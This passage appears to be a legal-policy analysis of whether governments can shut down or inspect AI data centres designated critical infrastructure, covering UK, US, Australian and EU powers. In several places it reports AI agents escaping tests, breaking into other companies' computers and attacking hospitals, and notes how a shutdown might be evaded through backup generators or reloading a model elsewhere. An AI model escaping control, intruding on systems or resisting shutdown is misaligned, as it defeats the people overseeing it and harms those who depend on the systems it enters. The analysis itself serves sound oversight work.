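Supporters of special offences argue that ordinary criminal law overlooks the harm to people who depend on a facility. Someone who pulled the emergency power switch in a data hall might break nothing, yet cut off a hospital's records. The ALEC draft's findings similarly say that general trespass and damage laws may not reflect the greater public danger. The danger to the grid is real. Progressive Hub's *A new bill in Oregon could target environmental protesters as terrorists*, which criticises these laws, acknowledges that legislators were citing actual attacks on substations in North Carolina, Washington and Oregon.

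Supporters' argument for heavier penalties justifies them for people who cause or intend serious disruption, but not a five-year maximum for someone who walks past a sign and harms nothing. Kentucky's law on tampering addresses the danger supporters describe more directly than Florida's law on entry does. A legislature could limit the offence to sites that host essential services, though prosecutors would then need evidence of what the computers were doing.

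Arrest figures show how often police have used section 7, but not whether they would use it against data-centre protesters. Police forces in England and Wales reported 612 arrests and 222 charges under the section between May 2023 and the end of 2025, according to the Home Office. The Metropolitan Police made 450 of those arrests. Arrests fell from 362 in the last eight months of 2023 to 114 in 2025. Four forces sent no data. The Home Office had no figures for convictions and did not break the arrests down by industry. All the arrests predate the addition of life sciences.

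To find out whether critical status makes a difference, researchers would need to know where each arrest happened, what offence police cited and what prosecutors charged. They could then compare sit-ins at data centres with sit-ins at warehouses in the same state. If the data-centre protesters regularly faced felony charges under the infrastructure law for conduct that brought the others a small fine, the status would be the likely cause. If both groups faced the same charges, prosecutors would not be using the power the ACLU warned about.

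Counting charges alone would understate the effect on protest. The Louisiana plaintiffs spent time in custody under a felony law although prosecutors never charged them. Greenpeace's *Fossil fuel anti-protest bills in Montana, Virginia and Illinois threaten free speech* argues that broad laws let the authorities threaten activists with prosecution even if they later drop the case. Some people will stay at home because of that threat, and arrest figures will not include them. Interviews with campaigners before and after a state adds data centres to its list of critical infrastructure could show how many do.

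## Whether a government can still order AI compute shut down

No statute in Britain, the United States, Australia or the European Union appears to forbid a government from shutting down an AI data centre that has been designated critical infrastructure. The government would still need a legal power that fits the situation, and legislators wrote most of the available ones for wars, hackers or disasters. A minister therefore has several options for dealing with an AI system that has broken into a hospital's network, but almost none for stopping a company from training a system next month that the minister is worried about.

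A government could order a whole building closed, have the landlord disconnect one tenant's chips, or tell a developer to withdraw a model wherever it runs. Closing a building does the most harm to bystanders. Withdrawing a model spares the building's other customers but depends on the developer's cooperation.

### National security directions in Britain

Part 4 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister give a company a binding direction if a compromised computer system, or the threat of one, puts national security at risk. The minister must consider the direction necessary and proportionate. Part 4 does not single out shutdowns, but its wording is broad. Under the related vendor directions, ministers could restrict the use of facilities or have a company disable equipment, according to the September amendments published by UK Parliament. The general power in clause 43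 has a similar list of measures, so a minister could presumably order a company to switch off a data hall.

The definition of a compromise limits the minister's power. It covers anything that harms a system's security, availability or reliability, and any unauthorised access to it. If an AI agent escaped from its developer and ran itself on a Slough data centre's computers without permission, the operator's own system would be compromised, so the minister could order the operator to isolate the machines or turn them off.

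If a paying customer's AI attacks hospitals from a data centre whose computers are working as they should, the compromised systems belong to the hospitals. Clause 43, as the government proposed to amend it, refers to systems that the recipient of the direction uses or relies on, so the minister could tell a hospital to disconnect but would have a weaker case for an order to the data centre. Such an order might still survive a legal challenge, because courts usually give ministers latitude on national security. Part 4 would not apply to a dangerous training run that goes to plan, because the run compromises nobody's system.

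The September amendments would also let ministers direct companies that the Bill does not otherwise regulate. Ministers could add a company only if they considered its activity essential to the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society, or if such an activity would be at risk without the company's goods or services. A developer with no customers would hardly meet either test, though its data centre would still come under the Bill if it were large enough. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations that add a company. In an urgent case the regulations could take effect immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

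Another of these amendments would give the same powers to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior minister in the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office leads on AI safety, according to the BBC report quoted by Slashdot, so the minister who signs the order would be in the same department as the officials who know most about dangerous models.

A direction would last until the minister revoked it. The government's default is to lay a copy before Parliament unless national security prevents it, according to a ministerial letter that Ben Spencer read to MPs, as recorded by UK Parliament. Under the Bill as introduced, a company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But imposing a fine takes time, and a company with a lot at stake might keep its machines running while it argued its case.

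The company could ask for judicial review. Lord Clement-Jones proposed an appeal to the Upper Tribunal that would have considered the merits of the case, as the Lords Constitution Committee had recommended. The appeal would have covered findings of non-compliance and fines, but not the direction itself, so a company would have had to disobey a direction before it could appeal.

### Emergency regulations

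The British government already has a much broader power under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets it make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. The King makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to health services, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI system shutting down hospitals or payment networks would qualify.

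A minister can use emergency regulations only if the emergency is happening or about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing law is too slow or too weak. Because of the last condition, once Part 4 is in force the minister would have to explain why a national security direction was not enough. That would be fairly easy to explain if a customer's AI were attacking from a data centre that was working normally.

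The regulations could let officials enter a data centre, turn off the machines and take them away. They may also provide for the seizure or destruction of property, with or without compensation. They expire after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does, though the government can make new ones. They cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison, and courts can strike them down if they are disproportionate or breach human rights.

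Ministers probably already have enough legal power to order a shutdown during a fast-moving attack. They are less likely to know which data hall to turn off, whom to telephone, or whether staff could isolate one tenant without cutting off the rest. The Act does not help with this, because nobody has to prepare for regulations that have not yet been made. It is also of little use against dangerous AI training, because a minister would have to show that a catastrophe was about to occur, and experts would probably disagree about that until it was too late to prevent it.

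### Sobel's last-resort clause

Alex Sobel's new clause 12 was mostly about preparation. It would have allowed ministers to write regulations giving themselves the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running there.

According to the text published by UK Parliament, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things: that someone or something had compromised a relevant computer system, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defined that as a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any of the following:

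- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant damage to Britain's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life

Operators of data centres used for AI would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Failure to comply would have been a crime. If officials reasonably believed that an operator was committing that crime or was about to, the regulations could have let them close the premises and turn off the systems themselves. This power would have gone beyond Part 4, which relies on directions and fines.

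The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown and try to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House could have ended the shutdown by voting against it, although either House can end emergency regulations that way. The clause also set no time limit on the shutdown.

The clause had serious gaps. It applied only to AI systems available to "a substantial number of individuals" in Britain or to providers of essential services. This excluded models still in training and those that only their developer's staff could use. It seems the clause would also have excluded a system that escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, before anyone outside the company could use it. Operators of training sites would have had to install the switch, but the minister could not have used it to stop training.

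The other gap is that the clause would have given only some operators a remedy in the High Court. An operator could have asked the court to confirm, change or cancel the government's requirements and to order compensation, but only if it was suspected of an offence and officials had used their powers against it. A company that obeyed the original order would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, which rarely leads to damages. It could therefore have had a worse route to compensation than a company whose premises officials had to enter by force.

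Redrafting could easily fix both problems, and the second may just be a mistake. Extending the clause to models in training would be a bigger political step, because the minister would be acting on a prediction about what a model will do. The clause proposed one way to improve such predictions: a report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency, including systems that could escape human oversight.

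It would also have required planning authorities to take account of government guidance on making shutdowns possible. A council might then have asked a developer to show where the shutdown switches would go before it granted permission. Including switches in the design is much cheaper than adding them to a finished building.

### What ministers have said since

The Commons passed the Bill on 16 June 2026 without the clause. Kelly reported that Lord Clement-Jones's version in the Lords also covered data centres. In August, Baroness Kidron took a less direct approach. She used an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to ask whether the Bill's definition of a digital service includes chatbots and the language models behind them. If it does, ministers could give national security directions to some AI developers as well as to the owners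 of the buildings they use.

The UK government's position changed during 2026. *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026) reported in March that the AI minister saw no need to give the national testing body more statutory powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. By 4 September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Sobel was due to present a separate bill on 8 September to ban the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was still considering narrower measures.

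Later that week the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch because people could still develop or misuse a blocked model abroad. The same argument applies to the access restrictions ministers were exploring, which would stop British users from misusing a model but not users abroad. Ministers may think partial protection is enough to justify access restrictions but not a kill switch, though they have not explained the difference.

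On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to help it investigate AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment would not stop an incident in progress. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* describes a stronger proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The centre wants an AI bill that would let the government demand information from AI companies in a crisis, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. These orders would go to developers, so they could apply wherever a developer rents its chips.

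Britain's new cyber law will almost certainly not include a shutdown power, because ministers still oppose one and neither of the government's two defeats in the Lords in October concerned the issue.

### Presidential powers in the United States

An American president cannot close a private business simply because the country faces an emergency. In 1952 President Truman seized the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to shut down an AI data centre would therefore need a statute, and Congress has not passed one for that purpose.

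The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A foreign party must also have an interest in the property involved. A president could use the Act to stop a Chinese company from renting American chips. It would be poorly suited to stopping an American developer from training a model in its own building, although a foreign investor in the company might let government lawyers argue that the Act applies. Each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

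Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a shutdown power. During a war or threat of war, it lets the president close any "facility or station for wire communication", and the power can last until six months after the threat ends. A data centre's cables and network equipment probably count as such a facility, but it is harder to argue that its AI chips do. Disconnecting the cables would stop an AI system from attacking anyone outside, but a training run could continue if its data were already in the building.

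The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. Its definition of national defence includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". A president could perhaps use it to reserve a cluster of chips for defensive work, which would displace a dangerous training run. That would be a new use of the Act, and a court might see it as a disguised ban. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

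Export controls are the only one of these tools that an administration is known to have used against a leading AI model. The June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's newest models. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the order in the June debate as a warning about Britain's dependence on American technology, according to the UK Parliament transcript. But export law controls who gets access to a technology. If Anthropic had been able to separate its American users from the rest, it could have complied and kept serving them, and the order would not have stopped it from training a successor.

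*Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, from NEPIC, a trade body for process industries in north-east England, calls the legal grounds for shutting down technology muddled and fragmented. The American statutes fit that description. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act might make them more coherent, but TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes the bill as still at a very early stage. The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, argues that AI is changing from a technology that answers questions into one that acts, for example by moving money or controlling transport, according to his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*.

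### Australia and the European Union

Australia has the most developed emergency powers over critical infrastructure, and they depend on an asset being classed as critical. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, the Home Affairs Minister can act when a serious incident affects a critical asset, or is about to, and threatens the country's stability, defence or security. The Minister can use these powers only if no other regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively.

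The minister can then authorise an order telling a company to do, or stop doing, a particular thing. The company must be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself, and the order must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. Disobeying it is punishable by up to two years in prison. If an order would not work, the government can have the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber-intelligence agency, alter or disconnect the computers, provided the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister also agree. Each authorisation lasts no more than 20 days, though the minister can issue another.

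The minister can direct a company that does not own the asset under attack. If an AI system in a Sydney data centre were disabling a critical hospital, the minister could direct the data centre because it belongs to a listed sector. The power therefore covers a case that Britain's Part 4 handles badly. But something critical must be in immediate danger, so the minister could not use the power to stop a dangerous training run at a site that nobody depends on.

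The EU's powers apply to models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can do so to enforce the provider's duties or to deal with a serious risk that affects the Union as a whole. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these orders with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can challenge a decision in the EU courts.

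An order to withdraw a model from the market applies whether the model's chips are in Dublin or Virginia, and whether or not the data centre has critical status. Other services in the building, such as a hospital's records, would stay online. However, the provider could comply and still run the model for its own staff, and a model that has not been released cannot be withdrawn. Any power to shut down the building itself would have to come from national law. NIS2 lets authorities temporarily suspend the licence or certificate of an essential company that ignores earlier orders, but data centres seldom need a licence to operate.

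| Power | Who can use it | Main test | What it reaches | How long it lasts | Challenge and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Part 4 directions (not yet law) | Secretary of State | National security risk from a compromised or threatened system | Regulated companies, and others that ministers specify as essential | Until revoked | Judicial review; no compensation scheme |
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Serious damage happening or imminent, and other law inadequate | Almost anything | 30 days, or seven without Parliament's approval | Judicial review; compensation optional |
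| UK: new clause 12 (proposed) | Secretary of State | Compromise linked to AI that poses a catastrophic risk | Data centres and the AI systems they make available | No limit | High Court could order compensation after forced action |
| US: economic emergency powers | President | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Property and transactions with a foreign interest | One year, renewable | Federal courts; property claim |
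| US: Communications Act, section 706 | President | War or threat of war | Wire communication facilities | Up to six months after the threat ends | Compensation for a takeover, none stated for a closure |
| US: Defense Production Act | President | Needed for national defence | Contracts, materials, services and facilities | While the Act is in force | Federal courts; property claim |
| US: export controls | Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy | Foreign access to a technology | Until lifted | Very limited court review |
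| Australia: government assistance | Home Affairs Minister, with two colleagues for direct intervention | Serious incident that affects a critical asset | Companies in listed sectors | 20 days, renewable | Judicial review; "just terms" if the state acquires property |
| EU: AI Act | European Commission | Breach of duties, or serious systemic risk | General-purpose models on the EU market | Until lifted | EU courts; ordinary claims for damages |

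### Who would pay

A 60-megawatt site can run about 30,000 advanced AI chips. If each earned $2 an hour, a shutdown would cost the owner about $1.4 million a day, or $43 million over the 30 days that British emergency regulations can last. Claims from customers could add substantially to that.

The Fifth Amendment requires the American government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. It usually has to pay if it occupies a business and runs it, but not necessarily if it only orders the business to stop work. In 1942 the government closed gold mines it considered unnecessary to the war effort, hoping that the miners would move to mines producing more useful metals. The mine owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the closure was not a taking, because the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them. The government would have the same defense if an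 AI company sued over an order to stop training. But the gold mine order was a wartime measure, and a court might be less willing to side with the government in peacetime, particularly if the ban were permanent.

British and American courts have also disagreed about property that the state destroys in an emergency. During the Second World War, the US Army blew up oil installations in Manila and the British Army blew up others in Burma to keep them from the Japanese. The US Supreme Court refused compensation in 1952. The House of Lords decided in 1964 that the British owners were entitled to it, but Parliament retrospectively cancelled that entitlement with the War Damage Act 1965. Human rights law would make such a cancellation harder today. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the state normally has to pay when it takes property but has more freedom when it only restricts how the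 owner uses it.

Operators also need protection from being sued by customers they disconnect on a minister's orders. The Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for complying with its orders, and Australian law does the same for companies that obey in good faith. Sobel's clause contained no such protection, though an English court would probably excuse an operator if the law had prevented it from performing the contract.

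An operator that expects compensation has less reason to resist or delay a shutdown order, and the cost to the taxpayer gives the minister a reason to keep the shutdown short.

### Cutting off the electricity

When electricity demand threatens to exceed supply, grid operators already cut power to some customers to keep the whole grid from failing. Engineers call this load shedding. Data centres use so much electricity that disconnecting a few can save many homes from a blackout.

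Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, requires large electricity users to have equipment that lets the utility cut their power during load shedding. It applies to sites that use at least 75 megawatts and connect to the grid after the end of that year. The law exempts certain gas facilities and any "critical load industrial customer", a term Texas reserves for industrial customers where a power cut would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition on their own premises. The exemption could cover a chemical plant that might leak, but not a data centre whose failure would stop a hospital's systems across town. The federal list of critical sectors does not affect who qualifies.

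Critical-load status generally moves a site down the list of customers to disconnect, but it does not guarantee that the site keeps its power. Someone also has to register the site. During the Texas blackouts of February 2021, utilities cut power to gas facilities whose owners had never registered them as critical, which left power stations short of fuel and made the blackouts worse.

Britain's arrangements are similar. Site owners must apply for protection from planned rolling power cuts, so designating a whole sector does not by itself protect any building. When the grid becomes unstable within seconds, automatic relays disconnect whole areas too quickly for anyone to check which sites are protected. On 9 August 2019, such relays helped to cut off about 1.1 million customers, including Newcastle Airport, although transport is a critical sector.

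The power to cut off electricity is not a general power to shut down AI compute. Grid operators have it to protect the grid, and a company could challenge a disconnection ordered for another purpose. British ministers' emergency powers over electricity likewise concern threats to energy supply. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 could authorise a disconnection for safety reasons, but they could equally authorise officials to turn off the chips directly.

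Cutting off grid power might not stop the machines. Most data centres have batteries that last for minutes and diesel for a day or more, and some AI sites have their own gas turbines. In January 2026 the US Energy Department let grid operators call on data centres' backup generators during a winter storm because the sites could do without the grid for a while. A government that wanted to stop the computing would have to shut down the generators too. That would cut power to every tenant in the building, and the developer could still load the last saved copy of the model on other chips and continue.

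### Whether critical status gets in the way

These laws give little support to the argument that critical status would shield AI from the state. None makes a site's status a defence to a shutdown order or requires the government to wait because of it. The status can even help the government. Australia's minister can act only if a critical asset is in danger, Britain's Part 4 would apply to companies because they provide something essential, and the American definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Safety regulators can also order nuclear reactors to shut down, even though the electricity they supply is critical.

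An operator's continuity duties would not help it much either, since a regulator could hardly punish a company for obeying a minister's lawful order.

The status matters more when a court considers whether an order is proportionate. Under all the British and Australian powers, the government must weigh the harm an order would prevent against the harm it would cause. A lawyer for the operator could cite the 2024 designation as the government's admission that data centres are vital. But the designation covers a whole sector and does not show what would happen if one data hall were shut down. A list of the hospitals that would lose access to their records would be much better evidence, and the lawyer could use it whether or not the site had critical status.

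The real obstacle is therefore reliance, and how serious it is depends on how the site is arranged. In a co-location building, the landlord can usually cut power to one tenant's racks and unplug their network cables without interrupting the other tenants. A cloud company can suspend one customer's account, even if that customer's work shares machines with other customers' work.

The difficult case is when people rely on the dangerous model itself. If thousands of clinics use a model to read scans, a minister cannot turn it off without affecting the clinics, however the switches are arranged. The data centre's legal status does not change this problem, which would be the same if the model ran abroad. The remedy is for the clinics to have a fallback, such as an older model or enough staff to read the scans.

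Parliament could settle most of the legal question by stating in the Bill that a site's critical status is no ground for refusing or delaying a safety order. If ministers or operators resisted that provision, their resistance would suggest that the status has more legal effect than it appears to. Without the provision, the question will stay open until a judge rules on a contested order.

When Anthropic withdrew its newest models in June 2026, its customers lost them overnight. Researchers could study how much essential services rely on AI by asking the hospitals, banks and utilities among those customers what stopped working and how long they took to switch to something else. If most switched within hours, governments have more freedom to order a shutdown than they may think. Ministers should identify any that needed weeks before ordering one.

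## Whether safety inspectors can enter and use what they find

Once the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is in force, British inspectors will be able to enter a data centre to check that it is secure, but not to find out what AI models a tenant is training there. Critical-infrastructure law in the European Union and the United States has a similar limit. The EU has a separate law for examining AI models, and the British government is trying to add a narrower version to the Bill.

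### Checking the building and checking the AI

A security inspector checks whether someone could break into a site or a fault could shut it down, and so examines the door locks, cooling controls, access list and records of past incidents. An AI-safety inspector checks what the chips are computing, what the resulting model can do, and whether the developer tested it before connecting it to anything. This inspector needs training logs, access to the model and conversations with the people who built it.

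A data centre can do well on a security inspection and badly on a safety inspection, or the reverse. A developer with excellent guards and encryption could be training a model that helps people make biological weapons, while a university with a broken door lock could be training one that forecasts rainfall. Security and safety overlap when someone steals a model or an AI agent breaks out of a test. An agent's escape is a security incident for the owner of any computers it enters, and it is also evidence about the model.

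Ministers designed the Bill for security. Westminster Brief records a minister calling the cyber risks to data centres "a major reason" for including them. In committee, the government rejected MPs' proposal for special reporting of AI incidents. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, the minister said that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give one source of risk undue priority. Westminster Brief also reports that the Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives in the Lords, complained that AI did not appear to feature in the legislation at all.

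### What Ofcom's inspectors could do

The inspection powers are in regulation 16 of the NIS Regulations 2018, which the Bill would extend to data centres. An inspector may enter an operator's premises at any reasonable time if there are reasonable grounds to think entry would help the inspection. Once inside, the inspector can demand documents, copy or remove them, take away equipment, question staff, and run tests or have the operator run them. Ofcom can send its own staff, appoint someone else or make the operator hire an Ofcom-approved inspector. The operator may also have to pay the reasonable costs of the inspection.

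Inspectors can use these powers only to check whether the operator is complying with the regulations or to gather evidence that it is not. English courts can stop a public body from using a statutory power for a purpose Parliament did not intend, so Ofcom could not use a security inspection as a pretext for assessing a tenant's model.

Suppose an AI developer rents a data hall in Slough. The inspector could examine the landlord's power and cooling records, because the landlord's security duties cover those systems. If the records showed the hall drawing nearly full power for eight weeks, a large training run would be one likely explanation, but the inspector would have no obvious right to examine the developer's servers to check. If the developer ran its own building, it would be the operator, so an inspector might ask how it protects the model from theft, but the questions would not extend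 to what the model can do.

To protect continuity, Regulation 16 also requires that before removing equipment or running tests, an inspector take appropriate steps to make sure the operator can still meet its duties under the regulations. This is sensible at a site that stores hospital records. An operator could cite the rule to delay a test that meant taking machines offline, though the inspector decides which steps are appropriate.

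Clause 47 of the Bill would also let inspectors check whether a company had obeyed a national security direction. The government's amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would extend this power to orders about risky suppliers. If a minister directed an operator to disconnect an AI agent that had broken into its network, an inspector could confirm that the machines were off the network. But inspectors could use the power only after a direction had been given, so it would not help them find a danger that ministers do not yet suspect.

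In the EU, the NIS2 directive gives national authorities similar powers over data centres, including on-site inspections, security audits and scans. American law is weaker, because CISA assesses critical infrastructure mostly at the operator's invitation. Federal inspectors had a right to enter high-risk chemical plants to check their security until July 2023, when Congress let the programme lapse.

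### What the AI Security Institute gets by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise to examine AI models but no statutory right to see them. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to MPs on 12 October (Narayan, 2026). The minister said that the government had been working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, including at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Institute was then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

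The arrangement works, but it depends on the companies' goodwill. A company can stop cooperating, or hand over a model a few days before release, leaving little time to test it. The minister also said that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, yet the government's inspectors need those companies' permission.

Several peers wanted to give the Institute's work a legal basis. An amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, in the list UK Parliament published in August, would have let the Institute set safety standards for certain frontier AI systems, inspect the systems and their developers' practices, and require a developer to suspend a system that failed. The powers would have applied only where a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer networks behind essential activities. An inspector could therefore have examined how a developer trained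 its model, but only after showing such a risk to the networks of something like a hospital or power grid.

Baroness Kidron's amendment went further by requiring the Institute's approval before anyone could offer in Britain an AI product that counted as a digital service under the Bill. Developers would have had to show that their products were "not capable of" crossing a series of red lines, such as resisting shutdown, copying themselves or helping to attack critical infrastructure. This would have given the Institute a strong reason to look inside every model. But no test can prove that a product meets this standard, because someone might still get a model to do something it never did in trials. A workable version would need to say how much testing is enough.

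### The October clause on AI incidents

By October the government had come to think the Bill needed to address AI. Narayan said that ministers were considering how the Bill could help with "loss of control risks", in which AI systems act beyond their instructions. The examples were identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and investigating incidents so that others could learn from them. Ministers had also begun to plan how the state should respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

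On 19 October, the government tabled its new clause. Smith describes broad powers to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. These would be the first British powers to inspect AI itself as well as the building that houses it.

The clause could cover developers, including foreign ones, as critical suppliers to the British companies that use their models. Smith thinks this could apply even where the customer has built on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, so the developer may never have heard of the customer.

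The number of developers this covers depends on how strictly regulators apply the test for critical suppliers. In August, Lord Ravensdale proposed, in the list published by UK Parliament, that nobody should become a critical supplier merely for serving one essential company. Regulators would have had to consider how many services relied on the supplier and how easily those services could replace it. Under that test, a developer whose model helps to run most of the country's electricity networks would qualify, but one that supplies only a single small utility probably would not.

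Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow the clause, and ministers will also set the duties of critical suppliers in regulations. Inspectors will therefore not be able to use the new powers as soon as the Bill receives Royal Assent. For AI safety, the most important detail still to be settled is whether a near miss inside a developer's own laboratory counts, since a dangerous ability is likely to appear there first.

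### The objections to the clause

Smith's main complaints are that the government introduced a major power over AI at the last substantive stage for amendments, apparently leaving a single day, 26 October, for proper scrutiny, and that Britain can't risk annoying the foreign companies whose models it depends on. Smith points out that someone had just used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and a country that gets such tools late will be slower to fix its software.

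The complaint about scrutiny is a good one, because a short debate on a finished text is a poor substitute for line-by-line committee review of a new power. The consultation will help with the details, but Parliament will have settled the principle by then.

The evidence on delay is less clear. The research Smith cites found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, which has a binding AI law. But the EU also has stricter rules on competition and other matters, and the British figure predates any of these inspection powers, so the comparison cannot show how much delay inspection would add.

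Some regulators already inspect foreign suppliers. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects overseas factories that make medicines for Americans, and can keep a factory's products out if the owner refuses. Britain could do something similar with AI, but it would need American consent to send inspectors into a data centre in Virginia. In practice, "anywhere in the world" would therefore mean demanding documents and test results from companies that want British customers.

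People who worry about dangerous AI make the opposite objection, that the clause is too narrow. It reaches developers through the essential services they supply, so a developer that trains a powerful model in Britain but sells it to nobody would probably escape. The government can fairly defend this scope on the grounds that this is a cyber-security Bill, and that the models most likely to harm hospitals and power stations are the ones those services already use. But a model can also attack a hospital that doesn't use it, as the OpenAI agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face.

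The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published a month before the clause, criticised British law for not targeting the companies that create AI systems. These companies can pass liability to the businesses that use their products, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination and privacy, but its argument also supports sending inspectors to the developer, since a power company cannot explain how someone else trained the model it rents.

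### The European Union's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act focuses inspection on the model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand technical documents and test results from developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If these aren't enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, and to the source code if necessary. Refusing access can bring the same fines as ignoring an order to withdraw a model.

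None of this requires a visit to a data centre, and the provisions on general-purpose models do not give the Commission a right to enter one, so the building's legal status is irrelevant. Without a right of entry, the Commission sees only the model a developer chooses to show it, and cannot directly check whether the developer is also running a more capable one.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a company's internal tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A developer whose agent escapes during a test of an unreleased model can argue that the exemption covers the whole episode and that the Commission therefore has no power to investigate.

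The weaker of two replies is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has broken into another company's computers is plainly in the real world. The Act defines such testing as something a developer does deliberately to gather data outside the laboratory, which fits an escape poorly. The stronger reply is that companies with a powerful model already on the European market must assess and reduce risks from the model's development as well as its use, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. On that reading, the Commission could ask about tests of a model that later went on the market, but it would have a much weaker case over a model that never did.

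The courts have not yet decided this. If they side with the developers, EU inspectors will be able to inspect a model only after its release, when a dangerous model may already have been running inside the company for months.

| Power | What officials can examine | Does it cover what the AI does? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: NIS Regulations, as the Bill would extend them | The operator's premises, documents, staff and systems | No | Not yet in force for data centres |
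| UK: inspections under Part 4 of the Bill | Whether a company obeyed a national security direction | Only if the direction concerns it | Not yet law |
| UK: October clause on AI incidents | AI companies and models with a link to essential services | Yes | Not yet law; regulations to follow |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Yes | Operating by agreement |
| EU: NIS2 | The provider's premises, systems and documents | No | In force through national law |
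| EU: AI Act | General-purpose models and their documentation | Yes, but perhaps not before release | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US: CISA | Mostly what operators volunteer | No | In operation; incident subpoenas await a final rule |

### Limits on using protected information

Critical-infrastructure law may prevent inspectors from acting on important things they learn. This is the best-documented way such law could obstruct AI safety, because American statutes already limit how inspectors can use what they find.

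The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 keeps an operator's voluntary submissions from the public and also restricts how officials can use them. Without the operator's written consent, federal officials may use a submission only for the Act's purposes, which concern the security of infrastructure. Criminal investigations and Congress are exempt from both restrictions. If an operator submitted a risk audit mentioning that a tenant had switched off the safeguards on its AI agents, a safety regulator could not base a civil case on the audit.

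The incident-reporting Act of 2022 has a similar rule. Federal, state and local governments may not use information obtained solely from a company's report to CISA to regulate or penalise that company, unless the agency concerned lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. But if a company stays silent and CISA has to subpoena it, CISA can pass what it learns to regulators and prosecutors.

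Neither law stops a regulator from getting the same facts independently. An agency with its own power to question AI developers could ask the tenant directly about its safeguards. But no federal agency appears to have a general power to inspect AI training, so the protected document might be the only one the government sees.

British regulators would have more freedom to share what they find. The minister told the Lords, in the debate recorded by Westminster Brief, that the Bill lets them share information for specified purposes, provided it is relevant and proportionate. If Ofcom's inspectors found that a tenant's AI was attacking hospitals, they could surely tell the police and the intelligence agencies. It is less clear what they could do with records that only suggested a very large training run, which is not an offence. Naming the AI Security Institute in the Bill as a permitted recipient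 would remove the doubt.

### Security clearance and access to the site

Inspectors of sensitive sites often need security clearance. British vetting normally expects applicants to have lived in the UK for at least five years for Security Check clearance and ten for Developed Vetting, the higher level. AI researchers often move between countries, so applying these minimums strictly could exclude some of the few people who can understand a training log.

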